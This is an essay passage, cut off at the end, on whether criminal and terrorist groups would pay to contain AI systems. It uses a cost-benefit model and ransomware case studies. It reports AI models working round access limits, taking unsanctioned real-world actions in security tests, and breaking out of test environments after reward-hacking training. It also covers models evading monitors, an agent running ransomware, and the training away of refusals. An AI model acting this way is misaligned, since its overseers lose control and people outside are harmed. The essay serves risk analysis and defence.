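# Incentives for criminal and terrorist groups to contain their own AI

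## Why would a criminal or terrorist group need to contain an AI?

Containing an AI means limiting what it can reach and do, so that it stays under its operators' control whatever its goals. Most discussion of containment concerns large AI companies, which employ safety researchers and are watched by governments, customers and shareholders. Criminal and terrorist groups have no such overseers. A group running a powerful AI would face the same technical problem as the companies, but would decide without outside scrutiny how much money, time and usefulness to give up for control. A gang that wants to get rich would plausibly decide differently from a sect that wants the world to end. No known group has yet faced this choice with an AI capable enough for it to matter much, so the evidence is indirect and conclusions are partly guesswork.

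### What containment is a substitute for

A general AI can carry out a large project by itself, whereas today's systems still need people to set tasks and step in. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on AI safety with a focus on the brain's algorithms, proposes a test in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that no AI has passed: it should be able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help.

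Alignment means making an AI want what its developers want it to want. Here, an AI "wants" something if its actions keep steering towards it, which implies nothing about feelings. Developers can't enter goals directly into a modern AI, so they reward behaviour during training and get whatever internal machinery happens to produce that behaviour. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes several ways this can go wrong. A large network can develop an internal process with a different objective from the one its makers specified. Networks also spread many concepts over the same neurons, which hides those concepts from anyone inspecting neurons one at a time. And a bad goal can survive attempts to correct it. Greater intelligence doesn't solve the problem, since a very capable system can pursue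 a very bad goal, and nearly any goal gives it some reason to resist shutdown and gather resources.

Companies train their models to help the public and to refuse to help with crimes. A fraud ring needs an AI that is loyal to the ring, or at least does what its bosses mean. If the ring's programmers train away a model's refusals, the model will assist with fraud, but it won't necessarily be loyal to them. Nobody knows how to guarantee that loyalty even in a well-funded laboratory, and a gang with a few programmers is unlikely to do better.

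A group that cannot get an AI it trusts can still contain one it doubts, much as a shop owner who cannot find an honest cashier can hire a doubtful one and count the till every night. Familiar measures include keeping the AI on machines with no network connection, limiting its tools, having a person approve each important action, monitoring it, and keeping an off switch. These measures do not change the AI's goals, and they all have drawbacks. An AI without internet access cannot do business online, and one that waits for approval works only as fast as the person approving. Autonomy is how much an AI may do without a person's approval, and more of it usually makes the AI both more useful and harder to contain.

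When containment fails, the result is escape, or loss of control, in which operators can no longer prevent, stop, correct or undo what the AI does, even if it has not copied itself to another computer. This is close to the definition that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use. They call loss of control hypothetical and concede that there is not yet hard evidence that AI could reach it. The warning signs are better documented. Researchers have caught AI systems deceiving their operators and getting round shutdown mechanisms, and some of the behaviours on the think tank's list have appeared in deployed products as well as in experiments.

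### Training a general AI from scratch

A small group could get a general AI either by training one from scratch or by altering a model that somebody else trained.

A criminal or terrorist group seems to have no hope of training a powerful AI from scratch at present. Language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and agents, owe much of their ability to the amount of computation that goes into them. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, and 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States. Most people in the field expect powerful AI to come from larger data centres and better versions of present methods. Byrnes guesses that over 95%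 of those who work on AI alignment, safety and governance think this way. If they are right, a few giant firms and perhaps some governments, rather than criminal or terrorist groups, will build the first general AI.

Byrnes disagrees. He holds that the human cortex is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about a hundred million similar units, and that the design of the whole brain has to fit into a rather small genome. People with brains of this design invented farming and computers, which evolution had never prepared them for. He concludes that a compact, general learning method exists in nature. In his view, language models lack such a method and compensate by imitating human text and using vast amounts of computation and engineering. He expects that someone will eventually work out a method like the brain's.

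The claim about hardware rests on an estimate of how much computation a brain does. Byrnes's earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), starts from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that signals cross the brain's synapses 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times per second and that each crossing is equivalent to 1 to 100 computer operations. Byrnes argues for the low end of both ranges, which gives at most 10¹⁴ operations per second. The RTX 4090, a high-end gaming graphics card of that year, can perform about that many. He expects the requirement to fall further, perhaps a hundredfold, because a programmer who understands the brain's method can write it directly for a computer chip instead of simulating each neuron. He compares this to simulating the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console. An exact simulation strained a PC running a thousand times faster than the console,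 while good-enough versions ran on PCs only about eight times faster. From these arguments, he estimated a 75% chance that a single gaming PC would be enough to run an AI with the inventive ability of the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed.

However, the 75% covers only running an AI, which takes far less computation than training it. The brain suggests that training may not need much computation either. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, a brain performs about 10²³ operations in thirty years, some two hundred times fewer than GPT-4's training needed. Byrnes guesses that training the new kind of AI would take a thousand times fewer than GPT-4. He thinks a single graphics card might need many months, but he expects developers to use something like ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks. Such chips are cheap and widely available, and governments could hardly keep track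 of them.

Byrnes thinks a method for training superintelligence is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, as of 2025. Once it is known, he expects tens of thousands of actors around the world to be able to train one from scratch. He also expects this kind of AI to be deceptive and indifferent to whether its makers live or die, unless there is a conceptual breakthrough. Without that breakthrough, a criminal or terrorist group that trained one would have an extremely capable AI and no way to align it.

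The estimate for training is the weakest part of the argument. Byrnes says that the ratio of training computation to running computation is about ten million times lower when estimated from brains than when extrapolated from language models, and that he has no great explanation for the gap. The median forecast of 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that running a human-level AI would take 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second five years after its first demonstration, about three thousand times Byrnes's estimate. He suspects that they were picturing a huge language model that barely meets a lower standard.

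Another objection, from a commenter on the 2025 essay, is that new methods start out crude. The commenter argues that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with a much bigger cluster will have used a wasteful early version of the same method, perhaps mixed with language models, to automate large parts of AI research. Simple ideas can also take a long time to get working. A thirty-page guide could convey the core of a modern language model, but it took many years of research to reach one. Byrnes had answered a similar objection in 2023 by pointing out that people run far more experiments on small machines than on giant ones, so a start-up or a university group could stumble on the method and push it to human level with whatever hardware it had.

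Evidence since then is mixed. Byrnes doubted that language models would ever be much more than useful research tools, and he gave the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem that might stay unsolved even with billions of dollars behind it. A proof found with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026, which counts against him, at least on how far present methods can go. But Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that none of six leading models could reliably meet Epoch's standards on eleven realistic tasks from its own work. The models fell short on open-ended tasks that call for broad judgement, which is roughly where Byrnes says language models are lacking.

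The dispute over who gets there first matters less for criminals and terrorists than it seems to, because a gang does not need to be first. If cheap training is possible, the commenter's version of events means that small groups would get it later, when large institutions already had powerful AI of their own (though Byrnes doubts that they would use it to protect everyone else). Nobody can yet tell whether a cheap method exists. It seems right to plan for it as a serious possibility some years off rather than as a certainty.

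### Retraining an open-weight model

The other route needs no new kind of AI. Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model, because its developer has published its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training produced. The developer pays for the training, and everyone else can start from the result. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a company can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw a model while it keeps the model on its own servers, but permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. Copies end up on private systems that no one can monitor, and users can often undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests.

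How far these models trail the best closed ones depends on how the gap is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, checks when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, gives an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026.

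The gap between open and closed models is longer in cybersecurity, the skill with the most obvious criminal use. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that the top open model of October 2026, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the underlying scores rest on only a few tests. AISI, which tested slightly older models, measured a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

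Several of these figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, probably because developers, knowingly or not, prepare their models for the public tests. Raschka's method also leaves out models that the laboratories have built but not released. A group that relies on downloads is probably using models about as capable as those the leading companies sold to the public three to ten months ago.

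The group also needs hardware to run the model it downloads. Kimi K3.1 Pro is built on the same base as a predecessor with 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Even compressed to half a byte each, that many parameters would fill the memory of nearly sixty RTX 4090 cards, and retraining a model takes more memory than running it. A rich ransomware gang could rent the hardware, but a poor group would have to settle for smaller models. Still, Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

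This route therefore gives small groups whatever the leading laboratories achieve, after a delay. If one of those laboratories builds a general AI, and some developer keeps publishing weights of that quality, small groups could have something comparable perhaps a year later. Neither condition is certain to hold. Developers may stop publishing weights, or may weaken a model before releasing it, as Moonshot did when it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attack code. It is unclear how well such reductions would hold up against a group determined to retrain the model.

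As of December 2026, no known criminal or terrorist group has trained a general AI from scratch, and criminals buy or borrow AI instead. *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) describes a trade in tools, prompts and access, with little interest in developing models. Part of that trade appears to be fraudulent. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) that analysts at the security firm Positive Technologies and ITMO University had studied the leaked source code of one "hacker AI" service sold on the dark web. They found an ordinary open model from the French company Mistral, instructed to act as an AI without restrictions. The advertised attack functions did not exist. About 200 of the service's more than 4,000 registered users had paid. AI agents have nonetheless begun to carry out crimes, including ransomware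 attacks, so criminals can face the problem of controlling AI well before any of them trains a general AI.

### Operators who may not want control

Almost all technical research on AI control assumes that the operator wants to keep the AI under control. Researchers ask which precautions would be enough at the lowest cost, and which tests would warn of trouble in time. The assumption is fairly safe for companies and states, which have the money and motive to take some basic precautions even during a race. In 2025, critics within the field objected that it fails for people working outside the laboratories. Once the weights of a capable model are public, some of the people who run and retrain it will take no precautions at all, and engineers and regulators have few solutions.

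A common reply is that the laboratories will stay ahead, find dangerous behaviour in their own models first, and raise the alarm before open models catch up. This would require the laboratories to report what they find, although researchers disagree on what would count as a serious warning. Every developer of open models would then have to stop publishing them, or governments worldwide would have to make them stop. This would have to happen within the lag between closed and open models, which is under a year by every measure above.

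A better defence of the research itself is that control techniques are useful only to people who want control, so researchers have to assume such a user when they design them, without believing that everyone wants control. AI that careful developers control may also help to defend against AI that others have let loose. Both points are fair, but they leave open which operators outside the laboratories would want control and what they would give up for it.

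A criminal or terrorist group's need to contain its AI probably depends on the group's goals. Profit-seeking criminals, such as ransomware gangs and fraud rings, want money and hope to live to spend it. Groups with political aims, such as insurgents and separatists, use violence to win territory, power or policy changes. Mass-casualty groups want to kill very many people, whether or not they expect to survive. Omnicidal groups want all humans dead, including their own members.

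## How much containment is worth paying for?

A group that runs an AI it doesn't trust has to decide when to stop adding precautions, since no number of them brings the risk to zero. The simple model below illustrates that choice with invented numbers and helps show which facts about a group matter most.

### A model of the decision

Suppose a group spends c million dollars on containment. The figure covers cash, and also the delays the group puts up with and the income it gives up by restricting the AI. If it took no precautions, the chance that the AI would escape at some point during its use is p₀. Each further million cuts the remaining chance by the same proportion, and a number k sets how large that proportion is. After spending c, the group faces an escape risk of

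p₀ · exp(−kc)

where exp is the exponential function. If k is 1, every million divides the risk by about 2.7. The group's stake, S, is what the group itself would lose in an escape, again in millions of dollars. It includes the lost use of the AI and any harm to the group. A group that cares only about its average result will choose the c that makes this total as small as possible:

c + p₀ · exp(−kc) · S

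The first term is the price of containment and the second is the expected loss from an escape. The group should keep spending for as long as another dollar saves more than a dollar of expected loss. At a given c, another dollar saves k · p₀ · exp(−kc) · S dollars, so the group stops where that quantity equals 1. Solving for c gives

c = ln(k · p₀ · S) / k

where ln is the natural logarithm. This holds when k · p₀ · S is greater than 1. Otherwise even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, and the group spends nothing. Putting the best c back into the risk formula leaves a residual risk of 1/(kS).

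A gang with p₀ = 0.5, k = 1 and S = 20 has an even chance of an escape if it takes no precautions, and would lose $20 million if one happened. It spends ln(10), or about $2.3 million, on containment and accepts a 5% risk. That spending cuts its expected loss from $10 million to $1 million. Reducing the risk further, to 1%, would cost another $1.6 million and save only $0.8 million, so a gang looking after its own interests wouldn't do it.

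The chance of escape, p₀, can be as high as 50% because it covers the whole time that the group uses the AI. If each task carried a one in 100,000 chance of escape, the total would pass 50% after about 70,000 tasks.

As long as the group knows p₀, the residual risk doesn't depend on it, because a group with a more dangerous AI spends enough extra on containment to end up with the same risk. Doubling the stake halves the residual risk and adds only $0.7 million to the group's spending. But a group with a stake of $2 million or less spends nothing and runs the full 50% risk.

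### Harm to outsiders

The gang's stake doesn't include other people's losses. Suppose an escape would also do $10 billion of damage to people outside the gang. Someone who counted those losses too would use a stake of $10,020 million, spend about $8.5 million and leave a risk of 0.01%. The extra $6.2 million would cut the outsiders' expected loss from $500 million to about $1 million, but the gang has no selfish reason to spend it.

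Economists have studied a milder version of this problem in accident law. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers people who can't pay in full for the harm they are legally liable for. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage can lose only the $30,000, so they treat the accident like a $30,000 one. Similarly, an electricity firm with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the firm can't lose more than it has. Shavell concludes that such people and firms take up risky activities too often and take too little care when they do.

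His injurers weigh the cost of care against the probability of an accident times the loss, as the gang does above. He proves that under strict liability, where injurers pay for any accident they cause, those with assets below a certain level take no care. Above that level, care rises with assets. The spending model follows the same pattern, with a cut-off at $2 million.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that empirical studies of environmental liability have found this effect to be strong, and that compulsory insurance can help. Trout also cites the economist T. Randolph Beard's point that someone who would lose everything in an accident gets a kind of discount on prevention, since the accident might have taken the money anyway. This changes little for the gang. If an escape would take whatever remained of its $20 million, its best spending on containment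 is $2.2 million instead of $2.3 million, because each dollar spent also leaves less to protect.

Hidden groups are an extreme case because they can avoid paying in two ways. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish injurers who cannot pay from "disappearing defendants", whom nobody catches. A criminal or terrorist group is usually both. If a court could take a further $5 million from the gang, and the gang put its chance of ever facing that court at 10%, its stake would rise by $500,000 and its spending on containment by about $25,000.

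The standard remedies don't help much either. Shavell considers compulsory insurance, minimum assets for anyone in a risky business, liability for employers and parent companies, safety regulation, and prison. All of them require the authorities to know who is running the risk, and a regulator can't inspect a server it doesn't know about. Trout also notes that nobody can buy insurance for deliberate misuse. Fear of prison might still deter a hidden group, though the consequences of being noticed can discourage some precautions as well as encourage others.

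So far, the model assumes that the gang cares nothing for strangers, which is too pessimistic for many groups. If the gang gave outsiders' losses 1% of the weight it gives its own, its stake would rise to $120 million. It would then spend $4.1 million on containment and leave a risk of 0.8%, about a sixth of the risk that the purely selfish gang accepts.

### If an escape would kill the group too

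An obvious reply is that a gang's members have all the reason they need to be careful. A court can take only what the gang owns, but the worst AI escapes would kill everyone, including them.

The reply has some force. Suppose the gang has twenty members who each value staying alive at $10 million, and any escape would kill everyone. Counting their lives raises the stake from $20 million to $220 million. Spending on containment then rises to $4.7 million, and the residual risk falls by a factor of eleven, from 5% to about 0.45%.

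But a 0.45% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 36 million expected deaths, and the gang has counted only twenty lives. If it valued every life as its members value their own, it would spend about $24 million and stop at a risk of one in 80 billion. Nobody should trust the formula at such extremes, but it is clear enough that the gang would spend more and accept less risk. Self-interest gives a group a reason to add precautions only while they are worth it to the group itself, so when the danger is to everyone, the group stops much too early.

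The result also depends heavily on the assumption that every escape is fatal to the group's members. An escaped AI might drain strangers' bank accounts or disable hospitals without harming its former owners. If the members think that only one escape in ten would kill them, their stake is $40 million. They then spend $3 million on containment and leave a 2.5% risk, which is close to the risk they started with.

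The reply also holds only if the group wants to live and believes it is in danger. Groups that seek mass death may not want to live, and for some of them the stake could even be negative. Any group can fail to believe it is in danger.

### Misjudging the danger

Suppose the gang wrongly believes that p₀ is 1%. Then k · p₀ · S is only 0.2, so the gang spends nothing and runs the full 50% risk. It puts its expected loss at $200,000, but the true figure is $10 million.

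This mistake harms the gang itself, so the gang would change its behaviour if it learned the truth. Better information would not change its indifference to the $10 billion at stake for outsiders.

Even a group that judges the danger correctly can misjudge how well its precautions work. If the gang thinks its precautions are twice as effective as they are (a k of 2 instead of 1), it spends $1.5 million and believes the risk is 2.5%, but the true risk is 11%. The table shows these cases, with true values of p₀ = 0.5 and k = 1 in every row.

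| What the group believes | Whose losses it counts | Spending | Actual escape risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | Its own | $2.3 million | 5% |
| The truth | Its own and outsiders' | $8.5 million | 0.01% |
| That p₀ is 1% | Its own | Nothing | 50% |
| That p₀ is 1% | Its own and outsiders' | $4.6 million | 0.5% |
| That precautions work twice as well | Its own | $1.5 million | 11% |

A group that underrates the danger fiftyfold but cares about outsiders ends up ten times safer than a selfish group with perfect information.

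A gang may well misjudge how much containment it needs. Trout finds conditions for such misjudgement among leading AI companies, because the industry is young and has many optimistic founders, and argues that overconfidence survives most easily where disasters are rare. A gang has the same problem and fewer people to point it out, and a long run without incidents can make it more overconfident. Fear could also lead it to spend too much on containment, but then it would lose only money.

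### What containment costs a rich laboratory

The example assumes that a million dollars buys a lot of safety, but the experience of well-funded organisations in 2026 suggests it may not.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic misjudged this risk even though it publishes regular reports on risk. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment, when it needed several.

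Finding the failures also took a lot of work. Anthropic reports that its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents, which happened in January but came to light only in August. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious. A gang would have far fewer transcripts to search, but it might not keep them or have anyone to read them.

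Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring, and paused work on most new features. It also froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. If an engineer costs half a million dollars a year, three months of work by 150 engineers costs about $19 million, nearly as much as the gang in the example has at stake. That estimate includes some work other than containment and leaves out the cost of delayed products.

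AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a security exercise, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest security tests in August. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that several teams worked on the repairs, with help from the national cyber security centre, before most testing could resume around the start of October.

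Less dramatic failures occurred in both tests and ordinary use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around limits on what it could reach. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which a model sent a police department a tip about a homicide. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal effects and were much less serious than the earlier incidents. The operators could still shut the models down, so none of this was escape in the full sense, but it does show capable models crossing boundaries that competent people had set.

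Monitoring is getting harder, though it might seem the easiest way to keep an AI both useful and safe. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving AI are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. Recent models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and in simulated tests they more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that laboratories locked their systems down quickly after the summer's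 incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind.

How much of this applies to a gang is debatable. Anthropic has to secure a whole company, with many models and a huge number of runs, whereas a gang may have one model and a few machines. A gang can also use free software and published advice, so its first few hundred thousand dollars might buy more containment than a laboratory's. Cutting the AI off from the internet costs little, but may make it nearly useless to an online gang.

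A gang's AI may also be more dangerous to begin with. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where its monitoring or its reviewers had found that a model could earn rewards without doing the task. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, more so than the same model before this training or several of Anthropic's public models. A small group that retrains a model on hastily made tasks that nobody checks could raise p₀ without noticing.

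### Where the model breaks down

The formula assumes that every million cuts the risk by the same proportion, however capable the AI is. A more capable AI would probably lower k. As k falls from 1 to about 0.27, the gang's spending rises from $2.3 million to $3.7 million, because it needs more containment to get the same protection. Below 0.27 its spending falls, reaching zero at 0.1, where the gang accepts the 50% risk. Someone who counted the outsiders' $10 billion would still spend about $62 million at that point. So a group that spends little on containment may think either that its AI is harmless or that containment is hopeless.

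Precautions may also have a minimum price, since a gang might need a specialist and a separate set of machines before it gets any protection. Containment saves the gang in the example about $6.7 million overall, so it will buy none if the minimum price is higher than that. A poor group may also be unable to afford containment that would pay for itself. With only $500,000 to spend, the gang would be left with a 30% risk.

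The most serious failure is that some of the risk may remain however much the gang can afford to spend. Suppose an AI is so capable that nothing the gang does can reduce the risk from the original 50% to below 30%. The gang then spends $1.4 million and faces a 35% risk. Someone who also counted outsiders' losses would spend $7.6 million and still face a risk of just over 30%. More containment hardly helps, so the main choice is whether to run the AI at all, which the formula leaves out. This is Shavell's other problem, that people who can't be made to pay take up risky activities too often. The gang's spending and expected losses total about $8.4 million, so it will run the AI if it expects to gain more than that. Counting outsiders' losses, running the AI would be worthwhile only if the gain exceeded $3 billion.

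## Would profit-seeking criminals contain their AI?

Self-interest probably gives profit-seeking criminals more reason to contain an AI than it gives any other kind of criminal or terrorist group. They want to live, stay out of prison and spend their money. They also need the society they steal from to keep working. A ransomware gang makes money by locking an organisation's data and charging to unlock it. It earns nothing from organisations that have collapsed, and its savings are worthless if nobody will accept them as payment.

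### What criminals would lose

How much a gang could lose depends on what it has handed over to the AI. An agent that pays for servers and collects ransoms needs access to the gang's cryptocurrency. If it moved the money elsewhere, the gang couldn't reverse the transfer or complain to a bank. An agent that picks victims and negotiates with them also builds a detailed record of the gang's crimes, and it could expose the members by accident as easily as on purpose. In the worst escapes, everyone would die, including the gang's members.

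Losing the AI itself may not hurt a criminal gang much. A gang that has retrained an open-weight model can download the same model and retrain it again, so an escape might interrupt its income for only a few weeks.

Prison is a bigger worry. The gang in the spending model had $20 million at stake. Suppose an escape would give the police a one-in-four chance of catching all twenty members, and each member would pay $2 million to avoid prison. The stake then rises by $10 million, so the gang spends $2.7 million on containment instead of $2.3 million, and the residual risk falls from 5% to 3.3%.

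Many gangs have far less to lose. *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats*, an analysis by the security firm ZeroFox, describes FunkSec, a group of inexperienced criminals who used AI to help write their ransomware. FunkSec claimed more than 85 victims in December 2024 and demanded about $10,000 on average. Even if every victim had paid in full, the month's income would have been around $850,000. A group with only that much at stake would fall below the spending model's $2 million cut-off and buy no containment.

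### The JADEPUFFER case

An extortion attack in late June 2026 gives some idea of how a criminal supervises an AI agent. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, calls it the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from end to end. Clark directs threat research at the cloud security firm Sysdig, which named the unknown operator JADEPUFFER.

The agent issued more than 600 batches of commands during the operation. When a login failed, it worked out the cause and sent a fix 31 seconds later, too fast for a person to have written it. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records on the victim's server, deleted the originals and left a ransom note with a Bitcoin address and an email contact. It also deleted whole databases.

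But the agent had generated a random encryption key, displayed it once, and never saved it or sent it anywhere. The victim could not have recovered the records by paying, because the operator had no key to sell. According to a comment in the agent's code, the agent had copied the databases to another server before deleting them. Sysdig found no evidence of a copy, so the operator may not have been able to return that data or threaten to publish it.

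The payment address was also odd because it appears throughout Bitcoin's technical documentation as a standard example, so it would have appeared many times in a language model's training data. If the model reproduced it from there, any ransom would have gone to a stranger. However, the address belongs to a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins, and its owner immediately moves every deposit elsewhere. The operator might own that wallet and have supplied the address on purpose. Clark cannot tell which explanation is right, because Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions.

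A competent person could have caught either mistake in a minute or two. It is less clear how much the mistakes cost the operator. A wrong address loses the ransom, but a missing key may not, because the victim might discover the problem only after paying. The missing key hurts the operator later, when other victims hear that paying is useless.

How much a criminal loses by failing to supply a working decryption key depends on whether they have a reputation to protect. Suppose an established gang attacks 100 organisations a year, demands $100,000 from each, and 30 of them pay. If word spread that its keys didn't work and only 20 paid, the gang would lose $1 million a year, which would pay for a lot of checking. A newcomer who plans to attack once and then change names would lose almost nothing.

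ZeroFox makes a similar argument about real gangs. Qilin, Akira and LockBit, three of the best-known ransomware groups, get much of their income from negotiated payments, which depend on victims believing they will receive a working key. ZeroFox therefore expects such groups to use AI for separate parts of an attack and to put off full autonomy until the tools are reliable enough for their business. It predicts that the next publicly identified case will come from an unknown or little-regarded group. Such a case would be weak evidence that established gangs are holding back, because, as ZeroFox also points out, they have good reason to hide their agents.

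### Was the operator simply unskilled?

Some security researchers think the case reveals more about the criminal than about the AI. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel, who objects that a human directed the agent and behaved like an amateur. Walton blames the operator for not making sure the agent stored the keys and for not giving it a payment address.

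Clark accepts part of this. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, he says that a person set up the operation, provided its servers and chose the victim. The agent also used an administrator's login that it had not found on the victim's systems, so a person had probably obtained it earlier.

Walton is right that nothing escaped here. The agent seems to have done roughly what its operator wanted, but badly. An unskilled operator still has a supervision problem, though. In the past, someone who couldn't look after an encryption key would have struggled to get far enough into an organisation's systems to need one. Now an agent can do the difficult work, so such a person can run an operation they aren't able to check.

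*Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* (Muncaster, 2026) suggests that the aim may instead have been mass destruction of data. In that case, the missing key would not have hindered the operator. The ransom note is evidence against this, but it is not decisive, because a vandal could leave one as a disguise.

The operator's later actions make extortion a more likely motive. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the same operator had returned by July 20 with purpose-built ransomware and the same email contact. This time the operator could recover the encryption key, so a victim who paid could in principle get the data back. The ransomware was designed to encrypt trained AI models, among other files, and Clark estimates that a typical business AI model would cost $75,000 to $500,000 to rebuild.

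Within about three weeks, the operator had therefore corrected the mistake that threatened the ransom, but there is no sign that the agent got less freedom. When an attempt to deliver the new program failed, the agent improvised another method and had it working in under six minutes.

According to ZeroFox, a ransomware program called Sicarii reportedly contained a bug, introduced by AI, that made recovery impossible even with a working decryption tool. FunkSec handled its keys so carelessly that the security company Avast could publish a free decryption tool for its victims. Criminals discover such mistakes fairly soon because they lose money. But they may get no such warning about an AI agent that would escape once in several thousand tasks.

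A person sometimes stays more closely involved. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes an attack on British schools by a partner of the 3AM ransomware group in September 2026. After a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, regardless of how much of the command had changed, while new tasks took minutes to begin. Baciu suggests that a person was choosing the steps and a model was handling the retries. This is an interpretation, because the security firm Bitdefender couldn't examine the attacker's machine. Even if it is correct, the person may have been choosing the steps because the model was bad at it, in which case the supervision would end as models improved.

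### How ransomware gangs restrain themselves

Ransomware gangs were limiting their own tools and partners well before they had AI agents, usually because too much damage is bad for business. One gang, DarkSide, appeared in 2020 and rented its software to other criminals it had vetted, in return for a share of their earnings. In May 2021 an attack with this software led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for several days.

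DarkSide had attracted far more attention than it wanted. "Our goal is to make money, and not creating problems for society," it said in a statement that Krebs on Security (2021) reproduces. The gang promised to start checking every company its partners wanted to attack. Verdict points out that this appeared to shift the blame onto a partner. Later the same week, DarkSide announced that it was closing, after losing access to its servers and some of its money, so it is impossible to know whether it would have kept the promise.

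DarkSide had also built a restriction into the software itself. Verdict reports that the ransomware did not target computers set to Russian and that the gang avoided former Soviet states. The usual explanation is that police in those countries tend to leave hackers alone as long as the victims are abroad. A gang that spares its home region has to add a few lines of code and give up some potential victims, but it gives the officers best placed to arrest its members less reason to do so.

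LockBit, a larger gang, went further and gave up a ransom. It also rented out its software, and its rules barred partners from encrypting systems at organisations where the damage could cause deaths, according to Security Affairs. On December 18, 2022, a partner attacked the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto anyway. Dark Reading's *Holiday Spirit?* reports that patients faced delays in diagnosis and treatment.

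LockBit apologised on December 30, according to ITPro's *LockBit issues rare apology for Toronto SickKids ransomware attack*. The gang released a free decryption tool and said it had expelled the partner. *LockBit 3.0 gives Sick Kids free decryptor* (2022) points out that the gang did not explain why this had taken nearly two weeks. By then the hospital had restored half of its priority systems on its own, so LockBit was probably giving up very little. The gang also applied its rule unevenly. Earlier that year it had demanded $10 million from a hospital near Paris, and it published patients' data when the hospital didn't pay.

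Rules like these suggest that profit-seeking criminals will accept restrictions on their tools when the restrictions are a small burden, the danger is obvious, and the gang itself would suffer from ignoring it. But gangs can easily drop such rules when they no longer benefit from them, as ALPHV did when it lifted its ban on attacking hospitals after a police operation against it.

Renting out software weakens the last of these conditions. LockBit took 20% of each ransom and left its partners the rest. Suppose a scandal would cost the whole network $10 million in future ransoms. The gang's leaders would lose $2 million. A partner who brings in 1% of the network's ransoms would lose only about $80,000, and so would have no selfish reason to spend more than that on preventing the scandal. If partners run their own AI agents, the people deciding how much to spend on containment may have much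 less at stake than the gang's leaders.

The leaders could make containment a condition of membership, much as LockBit banned attacks on certain hospitals, but this rule would be harder to enforce. An attack on a children's hospital makes the news, whereas the leaders couldn't tell that a partner had given an agent too much freedom until something went wrong.

### Choosing targets is easier than containing an agent

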